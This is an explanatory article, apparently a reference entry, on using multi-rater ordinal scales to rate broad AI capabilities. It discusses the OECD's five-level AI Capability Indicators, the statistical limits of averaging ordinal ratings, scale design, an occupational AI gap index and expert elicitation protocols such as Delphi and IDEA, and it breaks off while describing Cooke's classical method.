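# Multi-Rater Ordinal Scales for Rating the Broad Capabilities of AI Systems

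## What is a multi-rater ordinal scale, and why use one when AI systems can be tested?

A multi-rater ordinal scale is a rating method in which several people each place the same thing on a set of ordered levels, and someone then combines their ratings. "Ordinal" means that the levels are ranked, but nobody knows how far apart they are. Governments, companies and researchers use such scales to rate broad abilities of AI systems, such as social interaction or creativity, that lack an adequate direct test.

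In June 2025 the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body) published a five-level scale for social interaction by AI systems. At level 1 a system follows fixed scripts and does little more than detect that someone is present. At level 2 it recalls earlier encounters, picks up emotion from tone and context, and adapts slightly. At level 3 it interprets body language and infers what people intend, and at level 5 it fits into any social setting. Three experts asked to place the AI of late 2024 on this scale might judge it differently. One might think of GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and give it credit for its social memory. Another might think of AIBO, Sony's social robot, which has a body and some basic perception of people but solves social problems less well. The third might doubt that either can work out what a person wants.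 The OECD's actual expert group put both at level 2, although the systems' strengths hardly overlap. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives only the group's level, not each expert's, along with a warning that many researchers may disagree.

The people who assign levels are called raters, though a language model can also be one, and the thing they rate is called the target. A capability, such as social interaction, is a broad ability that we can't observe directly and must infer from performance on many tasks. Each level has a level descriptor, which describes what a system must be able to do to be at that level.

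In *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, an OECD report on methods for assessing AI, Staneva says any AI measure must provide consistent information (reliability) and reflect the capability it claims to measure (validity). With several raters, the main concern about consistency is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters give the same targets the same or similarly ordered levels. Raters can agree without their ratings being valid. If three experts all put a chatbot at level 3 because its condolences sound heartfelt, their ratings are perfectly reliable but measure the chatbot's prose rather than its grasp of people. When experts' ratings differ widely, they cannot all be right unless the experts are rating different things, which is often the case.

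### One output, one system, or the best that exists

In 2021 the OECD asked experts whether AI could solve the numeracy questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, and their ratings diverged strongly. Staneva attributes this partly to the experts having different kinds of AI in mind. The questions involved tables, graphs and images. Some experts judged whether a single system could handle all of them, while others assumed a set of narrow systems, each dealing with one type of question. The experts may have disagreed about what AI can do much less than their ratings suggest.

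The smallest target is a single output. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts scored AI responses one at a time, on factors such as empathy and keeping proper boundaries. Such a rating supports a conclusion only about that response to that prompt, because a system that gives one excellent answer may not usually do so. A conclusion about the system requires many outputs, produced for the sort of prompts it will receive in use.

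A buyer cares about a particular system. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank's innovation laboratory compared ten agent platforms, which are products for building AI agents that plan, use software tools and change a company's records. A panel of technologists, developers, subject experts and business staff rated each platform from 1 to 10 on nine capabilities, across three banking workloads. Ratings like these can guide a purchase, but they apply only to one version of a product in one setting. In this case, they also reflect only what the panel saw in live demonstrations and presentations under assisted conditions. A low mark for one platform does not count against the technology in general, since a rival product may do the job well.

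The OECD's levels instead describe the state of the art, meaning the best that any system can do. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* states this explicitly and adds that any specific system may lack some aspects of a capability. One system at level 3 is enough to put the state of the art at level 3 or higher. When the state of the art is level 3, no system is higher, but a particular system may still be at level 1. For creativity, the OECD gives level 3 and cites AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in games, but it puts typical large language models at level 2. Reading "AI is at level 3 in creativity" as a description of ChatGPT would therefore place it a level too high.

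Raters can also go wrong by combining features of different systems into one that doesn't exist. For example, an expert might credit "AI" with both GPT-4o's memory and AIBO's body, though neither OpenAI nor Sony had built a system with both. Vague wording makes this mistake more likely. The survey in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) asked participants how far current AI agents have various social abilities. It defined an AI agent as any machine-based system that processes information and works with some autonomy to make decisions, predictions or recommendations. Both a spam filter and a companion chatbot fit that definition, so two respondents may have given different answers because they pictured different systems.

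A state-of-the-art level also needs a date. The OECD's levels describe AI as of November 2024, before most of today's reasoning models and agents existed. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists updating them as a priority for 2026. Until they are updated, the levels are a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026.

### What tests leave open

Researchers routinely test AI systems, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Staneva accepts that such direct measures are more objective than expert judgement. There is little reason to prefer expert opinion when a good benchmark exists for a capability. But many capabilities have no good benchmark, and even a sound score can be hard to interpret.

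Benchmarks cover some AI capabilities better than others. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, while the OECD found relatively few that address the full complexity of social interaction and no comprehensive one for creativity. The gaps are worst at the top of the scales. Existing creativity metrics mainly measure effectiveness and diversity, which matter at the lower levels, and leave out the intentionality and self-assessment that define the higher ones. The OECD's experts therefore estimated the upper levels without solid performance measures.

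Some of these gaps are closing. *NICE* (2026) is a benchmark for the social intelligence of language models, with 11 dimensions covering how a model understands social information, acts on it, learns from feedback and follows norms. It still does not cover a robot's behaviour in a room full of people. It was also built using expert ratings. Sixteen experts scored each component of the framework on a four-point scale for necessity, relevance and discriminability, and the weights came from seven further sets of expert comparisons that passed a consistency check. A test like this moves expert judgement to an earlier stage rather than removing it.

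Testers must also infer capability from performance on tasks. A person who does well on a reading test can usually read other things too, and the statistics of human testing depend on such regularities. Staneva reports experts' concern that these regularities may not hold for machines, so that high performance on one task does not imply an underlying ability that carries over to others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, treats this as a problem of construct validity, that is, validity as defined above, applied to something that nobody can observe directly. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

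Instead of using raters, one could try to fix this by inferring capabilities statistically from results across many benchmarks, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does. The thesis argues that models from the social sciences don't account for scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI systems with size), so the "capabilities" they extract are often proxies for the system's size. It also argues that models from computer science don't account for measurement error and overfit the benchmarks at hand. The thesis combines the two approaches, and its combined model predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law models do. This is a serious alternative to asking experts, but only for capabilities that existing benchmarks test.

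Scores are also hard to compare with human ability. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. A minister cannot learn from that number whether AI could manage a rowdy classroom or negotiate a contract. A level described in terms of human abilities at least addresses that kind of question, and others can build on it. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the indicators with what occupations require to estimate which jobs AI is closest to being able to do. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists directly rated how far current AI could automate particular work tasks, with at least two specialists rating each task.

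The bank had a more practical reason. Public benchmarks mostly test a language model in a fixed set-up, but the bank was looking at whole products, whose memory, tools and controls matter as much as the model. Ali and colleagues explain that no public benchmark addressed the bank's regulatory duties either.

### The case against asking people

If two laboratories dispute a benchmark score, they can rerun the test by giving the same frozen model the same questions and examining the answers one by one. With a panel of raters, they can only ask for opinions again, and the members or their standards may have changed by then. Suppose a panel puts AI at level 2 for social interaction in 2024 and at level 3 two years later. We can't tell from the two levels alone whether AI improved, the panel gained new members, or the old members became easier to impress.

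Even a single round of ratings can be impossible to check afterwards. The bank did not keep individual panel members' marks, so Ali and colleagues could not calculate how closely the members agreed. They also found signs of a halo effect, in which a panel member's overall impression influences their marks for separate capabilities.

When researchers keep individual ratings, they can reveal wide disagreement between raters. In the mental health study, one expert gave 332 of 360 responses a score of 2 for their handling of boundaries, while another gave scores of 3, 4 and 5 on the same factor. The study attributes this to different standards for what counts as adequate, not to carelessness. A benchmark also has a standard, but it is the same for every system, and anyone with access to the scoring rule can read it.

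Raters are also prone to overrate AI systems on social interaction because, as the OECD notes, people tend to believe these systems are socially responsive even when they are not. Adding more raters will not help if they share this misperception.

These objections are strong, but they somewhat overstate the merits of tests. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, which found that many evaluations of AI agents are irreproducible in practice. Still, a benchmark's makers set questions and scoring rules in advance that others can criticise, whereas much of a rater's reasoning goes unrecorded. That seems a good reason to treat ratings as a stopgap and replace them, level by level, as tests appear. The OECD's plans fit this approach, with a workshop on the levels that lack tests scheduled for 2026 and the first work on new assessments for 2027.

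### Order without distance

Even if every rater is careful and well informed, their answers still have to be summarized in a way that suits the scale. Open Measure's *Ordinal Scale (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces the definition by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who described an ordinal scale as one that keeps its form under any change to its numbers that preserves their order. His classic example is the hardness of minerals, which can be ranked by which scratches which. Any increasing series of numbers records that ranking equally well. Medians and percentiles pick out the same position in the ranking whichever series is used, but the position of the mean can change.

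Suppose three raters place system X at levels 1, 4 and 4, and system Y at levels 2, 3 and 3. X has a mean of 3.0 and Y a mean of 2.67, so X appears to lead. If we renumber the five levels 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8, their order stays the same and no rater has changed their mind. But X's ratings become 1, 7 and 7, with a mean of 5.0, and Y's become 5, 6 and 6, with a mean of 5.67, so Y now leads.

It is easy to see where the reversal comes from. Write v1 to v5 for the numbers attached to the levels. X's total is v1 + 2·v4 and Y's is v2 + 2·v3, so X leads exactly when

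2 × (v4 − v3) > v2 − v1.

X is ahead if the step from level 1 to level 2 is less than twice as large as the step from level 3 to level 4. The usual numbering puts X ahead by assuming, without argument, that all steps are equal. On the social interaction scale, one would have to decide how the move from fixed scripts to slight adaptation compares with the move from inferring intentions to handling ambiguity in a group, which the descriptors do not specify.

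X still has the higher median, by 4 to 3 under the old numbers and by 7 to 6 under the new. That makes the median safer, but using it is also a choice, because it ignores how far down the scale X's one dissenting rater went, and that rater may have noticed a failure that the other two missed. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021), an essay by a statistician, makes the general point that an order on the levels does not by itself produce an order on sets of ratings. Counting how many raters put each system at or above each level shows why.

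| Placed at this level or higher | Raters of X | Raters of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Level 5 | 0 | 0 |

If one system had matched or beaten the other in every row, it could not have fallen behind under any numbering of the levels. But Y is ahead at level 2 and X is ahead at level 4, so someone has to decide which level matters more. A buyer who needs to rule out a socially inept system would look at the first row, while someone asking whether AI has reached level 4 at all would look at the third.

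Comparing the ratings pair by pair does not avoid the problem. X is higher than Y in six of the nine possible pairs, but the essay points out that such comparisons can form a cycle, even with only three raters. Suppose system Z has levels 3, 3 and 3, and system W has levels 2, 2 and 5. Then X is higher than Z in six of the nine pairs, Z is higher than W in six, and W is higher than X in five.

In practice people average ordinal ratings anyway. The bank took unweighted means of its panel's marks, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. This may do little harm when systems are far apart, as many of the bank's ten platforms were, but it does more when raters are split. X's three raters chose levels 1, 4 and 4, which gives a mean of 3.0, a level none of them chose. The mental health study objects to averaging for this reason, since the midpoint between experts with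 different standards may not reflect any expert's judgement. Publishing the individual levels at least lets readers see the split and decide what to make of the 1.

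## How are the levels of a capability scale defined?

Written descriptors define the levels of a capability scale, and ratings can only be as clear as those descriptors. If level 2 is "moderate social skill" and level 3 is "good social skill", two raters who agree about everything a chatbot does may still choose different levels. Careful designers therefore describe each level with examples of behaviour and check that other people understand the examples as they do.

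### Examples that judges agree on

Psychologists developed such a check for rating people at work. In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall published a method for building behaviourally anchored rating scales, which use short descriptions of behaviour to mark the points from bad to good. They worked with head nurses, who had to rate the nurses they supervised.

People who know the job start by naming the qualities that matter in it and collecting examples of good, middling and poor behaviour for each quality. The designers then shuffle the examples and give them to new judges, who decide which quality each example belongs to. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, because translators similarly check whether a text has kept its meaning by having someone translate it back into the original language. The designers drop any example that the judges often assign to a different quality.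 Judges also rate how good the behaviour in each example is, and only the examples whose ratings are close together become anchors of the scale.

Both checks would be useful for AI. Take the example "the chatbot remembers that the user's father has died and does not suggest a Father's Day gift". Some judges might file it under social interaction and others under memory, so two raters could use it to give credit for different capabilities. Every judge might file "the robot stops talking when two people turn to face each other" under social interaction, but if they place it at levels 2, 3, 3 and 5, it cannot anchor any level.

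Retranslation tests whether people read an example in the same way. It can't show that AI systems acquire abilities in the order the scale lists them. That order is a fairly safe assumption for nurses, since someone who can calm a violent patient can presumably also greet a polite one. But AI systems often succeed at hard tasks while failing at easy ones, which is a problem for any scale that puts several abilities into one level.

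### A scale that failed

In September 2022 the OECD tried out a scale that had few examples of any kind. It wanted to know how AI would do on nine practical tasks from tests that certify workers in fields such as nursing and metalwork. It borrowed 18 capabilities, each with three levels, from a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute report on automation, and selected the few that seemed most relevant to each task. For each selected capability, experts then rated the level AI had reached in the context of the task and the level a human would need.

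The idea was sensible because AI with level 2 dexterity or higher should manage the part of a task that needs level 2 dexterity. It also meant that computer scientists who know nothing about metalwork could focus on the technology instead of the trade.

But the levels were too vague to support the comparison. Kalamova reproduces all of them in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. For social and emotional reasoning, level 1 is "basic", level 2 is "more advanced" and level 3 is "high human-like", so each expert has to decide where basic ends. For creativity, level 3 is "no similarity to existing ideas/concepts". Most great novels would not meet that description because they draw on existing ideas, though a page of random letters arguably would.

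Some of the few examples were listed under the wrong capability, a mistake that retranslation is meant to catch. The level 1 examples for social and emotional sensing were detecting objects, light and temperature, which also appear under sensory perception and have nothing to do with emotions. The experts complained that "web crawl results", the level 1 example for natural language generation, belonged under information retrieval, a separate capability on the same list.

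The experts also couldn't tell what "human-level" meant. The scale mentioned quartiles, but these did not correspond to the human benchmark, and terms such as accuracy and complexity had no thresholds. One of the few concrete anchors was picking up an egg, for level 2 dexterity. The experts found that AI often fell between levels and thought most capabilities needed at least five levels. They advised the OECD to keep the word "human" out of the labels.

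The questions were also ambiguous, so better descriptors would not have solved every problem. Some experts did not know whether to rate AI's general ability or only its ability in the task at hand. Some demanded more of humans than of AI on tasks with a social side, because they thought customers forgive a machine more readily. Many answered "Don't know" when asked about AI's level.

For each expert and task, the OECD calculated the share of capabilities in which AI matched or exceeded the human requirement, then averaged these shares across experts. It compared the averages with the results of a July 2022 study in which experts had stated how confident they were that AI could do each task as a whole. The results were similar for some tasks but differed for others.

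This mismatch is weaker evidence against the scale than the experts' complaints, because the two measures can diverge even with perfect descriptors. Suppose a task needs five capabilities and AI has four of them. AI scores 80%, but if the missing capability is the dexterity to handle a patient, AI can't do the task and an expert's confidence should be close to zero. Kalamova points out that the calculation treats all capabilities as equally important, and that meeting most of them may not be enough.

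The OECD concluded that it should develop anchor tasks for every level. Its model was O*NET, a United States database of occupations that illustrates levels of ability with specific tasks.

### Nine scales with five levels

The OECD published the replacement, a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, in June 2025. It has nine scales. Three cover seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. Metacognition means keeping track of one's own thinking, such as noticing that one doesn't know something. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the release.

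A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and a different team wrote each one. The social interaction scale has 14 named authors, and the knowledge, learning and memory scale has only one, Christian Lebiere. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed the work. Some judged whether the whole framework was complete, and others examined a scale in their own field.

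Each scale runs from level 1, problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are meant to differ in kind and to be ordered by their difficulty for AI. The descriptors are typically written by splitting an ability into dimensions and describing how each one develops. The OECD's social interaction scale has seven dimensions, and each level includes requirements for all of them. Three concern the setting (whether the system has a body, a social memory and an identity of its own), and four concern skills (communication, handling emotions, perceiving people and solving social problems).

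These descriptors are far more concrete than those of 2022, and most come with example tasks. But the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes peer review of the descriptors and no sorting test like Smith and Kendall's. The difference matters because a reviewer who reads a description under the heading "level 4" already knows its intended level.

The OECD acknowledges an inconsistency between its scales that a sorting test might have caught. Language models are prone to hallucination, which means they present false information as true. This problem disappears at level 5 of the knowledge scale, and critical thinking appears at level 5 of the language scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. Judges asked to assign "checks a claim before stating it" to a level would have had good reason to choose level 3 or level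 5. The OECD says that future versions may need to make the scales consistent.

### The language scale, level by level

The language scale, for example, has six dimensions for raters to consider: the handling of meaning, the forms of input and output (such as text and speech), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning.

At level 1, a system matches keywords. It works with text in one language, contains no knowledge about the world and follows rules that people wrote. The typical task is a keyword search of the web.

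At level 2, a system produces grammatical sentences and solves basic problems, using knowledge from a single body of text. It handles two forms of input or output in the most widely documented languages. Improving it may require retraining it or redesigning much of it. The OECD places Apple's Siri near the bottom of this level because its knowledge and reasoning are weak.

A Level 3 system must reliably get meanings right, draw on several bodies of text and show some logical and social reasoning. It handles most forms of input and a variety of languages, including some for which it has only modest training data. Developers can improve it by fine-tuning (training it a little further). Typical tasks include essay scoring and text classification.

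By level 4, the system interprets context properly, has knowledge on the scale of the whole web and can use languages that have little written material. It learns continuously, so new versions need no major redesign. The typical task at this level is dialogue.

Level 5 adds style, tone and humour, critical thinking, and current knowledge of the world. The system learns continuously and can learn any language during use from a small amount of data. A typical task is describing videos.

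The tasks and the descriptions don't always point to the same level. Dialogue is a level 4 task, yet the OECD put the dialogue system ChatGPT at level 3. Level 4 presumably requires a more demanding kind of dialogue, but the scale does not specify it. A rater could reasonably choose level 4 based on the tasks, but would stop at level 3 based on the description, because ChatGPT's underlying model did not learn continuously.

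Another problem with the learning dimension is that part of it concerns how engineers build a system rather than what the system can do. Two systems that write and converse equally well could end up at different levels because one needs a redesign for every new version and the other doesn't. That difference may be useful to know about a technology, but it has little to do with language, and it would mislead an employer who wants to know whether AI can write a report.

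### The levels that AI received

The OECD placed the state of the art at level 3 on four scales and at level 2 on the other five.

| Scale | Level, November 2024 | Systems at that level | Main obstacles to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | The most advanced language models | Weak reasoning, hallucination |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's AIBO robot | Inferring what people intend |
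| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, such as logistics planners | Reliably solving problems put in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Self-assessment, adapting to changing surroundings |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | Unfamiliar information, judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Learning through interaction with the world |
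| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision systems | Large changes in lighting and objects, learning from feedback |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories | Clutter and moving surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Tasks with many steps, reliable work with people |

AI landed near the middle of these scales because the OECD put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The OECD calls the cluster at levels 2 and 3 an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. If it had divided AI's past into more steps and its future into fewer, the same systems would have received higher levels. The table therefore doesn't show that AI was about halfway to human ability, and its last two columns are more informative than the numbers.

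The evidence behind the levels varies. The vision team sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half of them at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. It also collected judgements from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT on 32 component abilities. For knowledge, learning and memory, Lebiere examined how systems are designed and worked out what they could store, retrieve and learn. The metacognition team used three existing benchmarks and estimated how much metacognition each question required. It placed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", which the OECD recorded as 2 in its summary table.

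The OECD fixed all these levels in November 2024 and planned a first update for early 2026. In June 2026, the publication list on the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page included a new study of occupations from 26 May but no new edition of the ratings, so the November 2024 levels were apparently still the official ones.

### Part of level 4 but not all of level 3

A scale with several dimensions works smoothly only if the dimensions advance together, and often they don't. The OECD noted that, on its problem-solving scale, language models could take on problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

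The OECD has published two different rules for deciding a system's level. According to its overview of the ratings, a system must consistently and reliably have "most aspects" of the capability described at a level to be rated at that level. According to its account of the method, AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. These rules can put the same system at very different levels. Suppose each level has five aspects, and a system has all of them at levels 1 and 2, two at level 3 and three at level 4. The first rule seems to put the system at level 4, because it has most of that level's aspects. Under the second rule, it can't be above level 2.

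In practice, the OECD seems to have been lenient on some scales and strict on others. It put language models at level 3 for language, although they hallucinated, reasoned unreliably and could not learn as they went along, because they had most of the other aspects. It put them at level 1 for problem solving, which matches their weakest dimension, citing hallucination and brittleness. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the published rules don't include one. In vision, it found a few systems with limited level 4 abilities but kept the state of the art at level 3 because those abilities were unreliable.

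Always using the strict rule would remove the ambiguity. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels of this kind for AI agents. It groups abilities into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and tests each family with several sets of tasks. An agent's score for a family is its worst result on those sets. To reach a level, the agent must pass that level's threshold in every family.

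Under this rule, a system at level 3 is guaranteed to have at least level 3 ability in every respect, which is the kind of assurance a hospital would want before it let a robot near patients. But the system's level then depends entirely on its worst ability. If that were memory, and the system improved enormously in everything else, its level would not change, and a government that used the scale as an early warning would miss the improvement.

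The better solution is to publish a level for each dimension and treat the overall level as a rough summary. Readers would then see that language models were at level 3 for understanding a problem's wording but at level 1 for the range of problems they could solve. This would take little extra work where the analysis already exists. The social interaction team, for example, examined several well-known systems on all seven of its dimensions.

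### Which humans?

The top level of every OECD scale refers to human ability, but the humans used for comparison differ between scales. Creativity at level 4 mirrors that of the general population, and at level 5 it equals that of world-class creators, for example in writing an autobiographical book that becomes an international bestseller. A level 5 example on the metacognition scale is an assistant that has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse, decide what counts as a close enough match and email the file to a colleague. Most office workers could do this. Level 5 on the language scale includes learning any language on the fly from a small amount of data, which no human can do.

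The OECD admits that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and it plans to make these baselines clearer. Until it does, level 5 can't be treated as the same endpoint on every scale, although the OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales might be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence.

Two papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead try to fix the human baseline in advance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is more specific and proposes giving AI the same tasks, instructions and tools as a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

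The best-known alternative, the "Levels of AGI" that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, defines the levels themselves by comparison with people. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises them, a system is Competent if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th percentile and Exceptional at the 99th. The level above these is superhuman, for systems that outperform everyone.

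The choice of comparison group can change a system's level. A model might draft contracts better than 95 in 100 adults with a secondary education but worse than most lawyers. It would pass the Expert threshold when compared with the general group, but fall below Competent when compared with people who have the relevant skill, which is the comparison Morris and colleagues intended. Their choice seems right for questions about work, since an employer would compare the model with a lawyer.

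Morris and colleagues also rate performance separately from breadth, recording whether a system is narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a table that places the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at the 99th-percentile level, but only as narrow systems. At the time, no general system had reached even the Competent level. The OECD's scales combine performance and breadth in a single rating. Logistics planners are superhuman within their narrow domains, but the OECD places them at level 2 for problem solving because those domains are so narrow. The rating alone therefore doesn't show that they outperform people within those domains.

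Percentiles require a test that many people have taken, and the OECD built its scales partly because many abilities have no such test. To tell whether a chatbot is at the 90th percentile for comforting the bereaved, raters would still have to judge its efforts alongside those of many people. Percentiles are also ordinal. They show what share of people a system outperforms, but moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th may take more or less improvement than moving from the 50th to the 90th.

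The OECD objects that definitions such as outperforming 100% of humans are abstract and hard to measure. The objection is fair, though writing a bestselling autobiography is not a practical test either. Percentile levels have a clearer baseline, while the OECD's descriptors give a better idea of what a system can do. A scale could have both if its designers gave each level's anchor tasks to a defined group of people and reported how many succeeded.

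### Turning levels into gaps

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (26 May 2026) puts the OECD's levels to a new use by expressing the comparison of AI with occupations as a number, the AI Capability Gap index. A low value means AI is close to having the capabilities an occupation needs.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* had set out the plan a year earlier. Job experts would judge the level required on each scale for a sample of occupations and tasks. The OECD would then use AI and statistical inference to extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET, which covers about 900 occupations, and calculate the gap between each requirement and AI's current level.

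For example, the OECD tentatively judged that adapting lessons to the needs of different students requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI was at level 3 in language, 2 in social interaction and 2 in problem solving, so it fell short by 2, 3 and 2 levels.

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* refers to the result as a "total gap index", which suggests that the OECD adds up the shortfalls. The simplest formula that fits is

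gap = sum over the nine scales of max(0, required level − AI's level).

The "max" means a surplus on one scale can't make up for a shortfall on another. With this formula, three scales alone give the teaching task a gap of 7. Education occupations have a published average of only 5.8, so either the OECD set lower requirements for whole occupations than for this one task, or its actual formula is different.

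Il Foglio's *In Italia c'è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell'AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026) reports values from 0.8 for office and administrative support to 6.4 for social services. Food preparation is at 2.5, sales at 2.6, management at 5.5 and legal work at 5.8. The newspaper also applied the method to Italian employment figures and estimated that about 1.8 million office workers are exposed in theory, but stressed that they are not about to lose their jobs. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* notes that the OECD also presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast.

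Ordinal levels permit part of this arithmetic. Checking whether a job requires a higher level than AI has reached on a given scale depends only on the order of the levels, so it is legitimate to count the scales on which AI falls short, if one accepts giving each scale the same weight. The 2022 study did essentially this when it calculated the share of capabilities in which AI met the requirement. Although the study's descriptors were poor, this calculation was sounder than summing the gaps.

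Subtracting levels, by contrast, assumes that every step on a scale is the same size. Adding the results across scales also assumes that a step in language equals a step in manipulation. Two invented jobs show why this matters. Job A requires level 5 in language, where AI is at level 3, and AI meets all its other requirements, so the job's gap is 2. Job B requires level 3 in social interaction, problem solving and manipulation, and AI is at level 2 in each, so its gap is 3. Job A appears more exposed. But if each of the last two steps in language is twice as large as the other steps, Job A's gap is 4 and the order is reversed, just as renumbering the levels can reverse the order of two averages. That assumption is plausible, given what level 5 in language involves.

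If one job requires no more than another on any of the nine scales, its gap can't be larger, however the levels are numbered. The broad contrast between office support and social services may well be a case like this, or close to one. The difference between 2.5 for food preparation and 2.6 for sales is meaningful only if we assume the levels are equally spaced, and the same is probably true of the difference between legal work and social services. The OECD could test which rankings are robust by recalculating the index with several spacings of the levels and reporting which occupations change places.

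The index also depends on how old the ratings are, and it appears to use those from November 2024. If an update moved AI from level 3 to level 4 in language, the formula above would reduce the gap by one point for every job that requires level 4 or 5, which is more than the difference between management and social services.

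## How are ratings collected from a panel of experts?

To place AI on a scale, someone has to choose the experts, ask them questions and combine their answers into one rating. A fixed procedure for doing this is called an elicitation protocol. Without one, the rating can depend on who speaks first in a meeting.

Baret, Révai and colleagues reviewed expert elicitation protocols for the OECD and distinguish two ways of combining experts' views. In behavioural aggregation, experts discuss a question until they reach a common answer. In mathematical aggregation, they answer separately and an analyst combines the answers, for example by averaging them. Many protocols mix the two, and no single protocol is standard. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for use in healthcare because no prescriptive guidance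 was available.

### Surveys, meetings and second rounds

The simplest protocol is a one-shot survey. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, and the analyst usually averages the answers with equal weights. Because the experts don't interact, a famous professor can't sway the others, and nobody has to contradict a colleague in public. A survey is also a cheap way to reach many people. But nobody corrects an expert who misreads a question, and if only one of 11 experts knows about a new robot that can fold laundry, the other ten will rate AI's dexterity without taking it into account.

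Facilitated consensus, as in the Sheffield method, relies on discussion instead. The experts meet, usually in person, and a facilitator leads them towards a joint answer. Discussion spreads knowledge that only one or two of them have. It also lets experts defer to those who know more about a topic, as a language specialist might defer to a roboticist about robot hands. The facilitator needs skill to involve everyone, stop the discussion from ending too early and keep their own opinions out of it. Meetings are also expensive and limit the size of the panel. Baret and colleagues warn that badly run discussions can lead to overconfidence, more extreme views and groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts. A joint answer of "level 3" then looks like agreement even if half the group privately favoured level 2.

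The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from each other without this pressure. Experts first answer alone and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, the experts revise their own, and the process repeats until they agree or the organisers stop. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a dominant person to impose a view. The main drawback is the time it takes, because busy people have to go through the questions again in each round. If the summary doesn't include reasons, experts also have little to learn from, and some may move towards the average only because it is the average.

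IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion but keeps the ratings private. Experts research each question and give a first estimate. They then see how their answers compare, discuss the evidence and the wording, and give a second estimate. The analyst combines these second estimates. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes how experts give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, which helps reduce overconfidence. On a capability scale, an expert might answer "level 3, possibly 2, certainly not above 4".

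In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) invited 305 people to estimate future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Of these, 101 consented, 76 completed the first round and 58 completed the second. For ten days between the rounds, a facilitator collected comments and emailed them to each group. The facilitator also clarified two questions that the first answers had shown to be ambiguous. One participant realised that he had written 60 where he meant 0.6. In the second round, 45 of the 58 changed at least one estimate. When checked against the real figures, the groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the discussion had improved both.

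IDEA also works for scores. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score emerging issues, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds and deliberately did not seek consensus. This approach seems the best general model for rating AI capabilities, because it corrects misunderstandings without hiding genuine disagreement.

### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's classical method, set out in 1991, tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For an AI panel, the analyst might ask the experts to estimate an unpublished benchmark score. The method is mainly meant to reduce overconfidence, but it also prevents an expert's status from determining their influence.

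For each seed question, the expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, the true values should fall into the four ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

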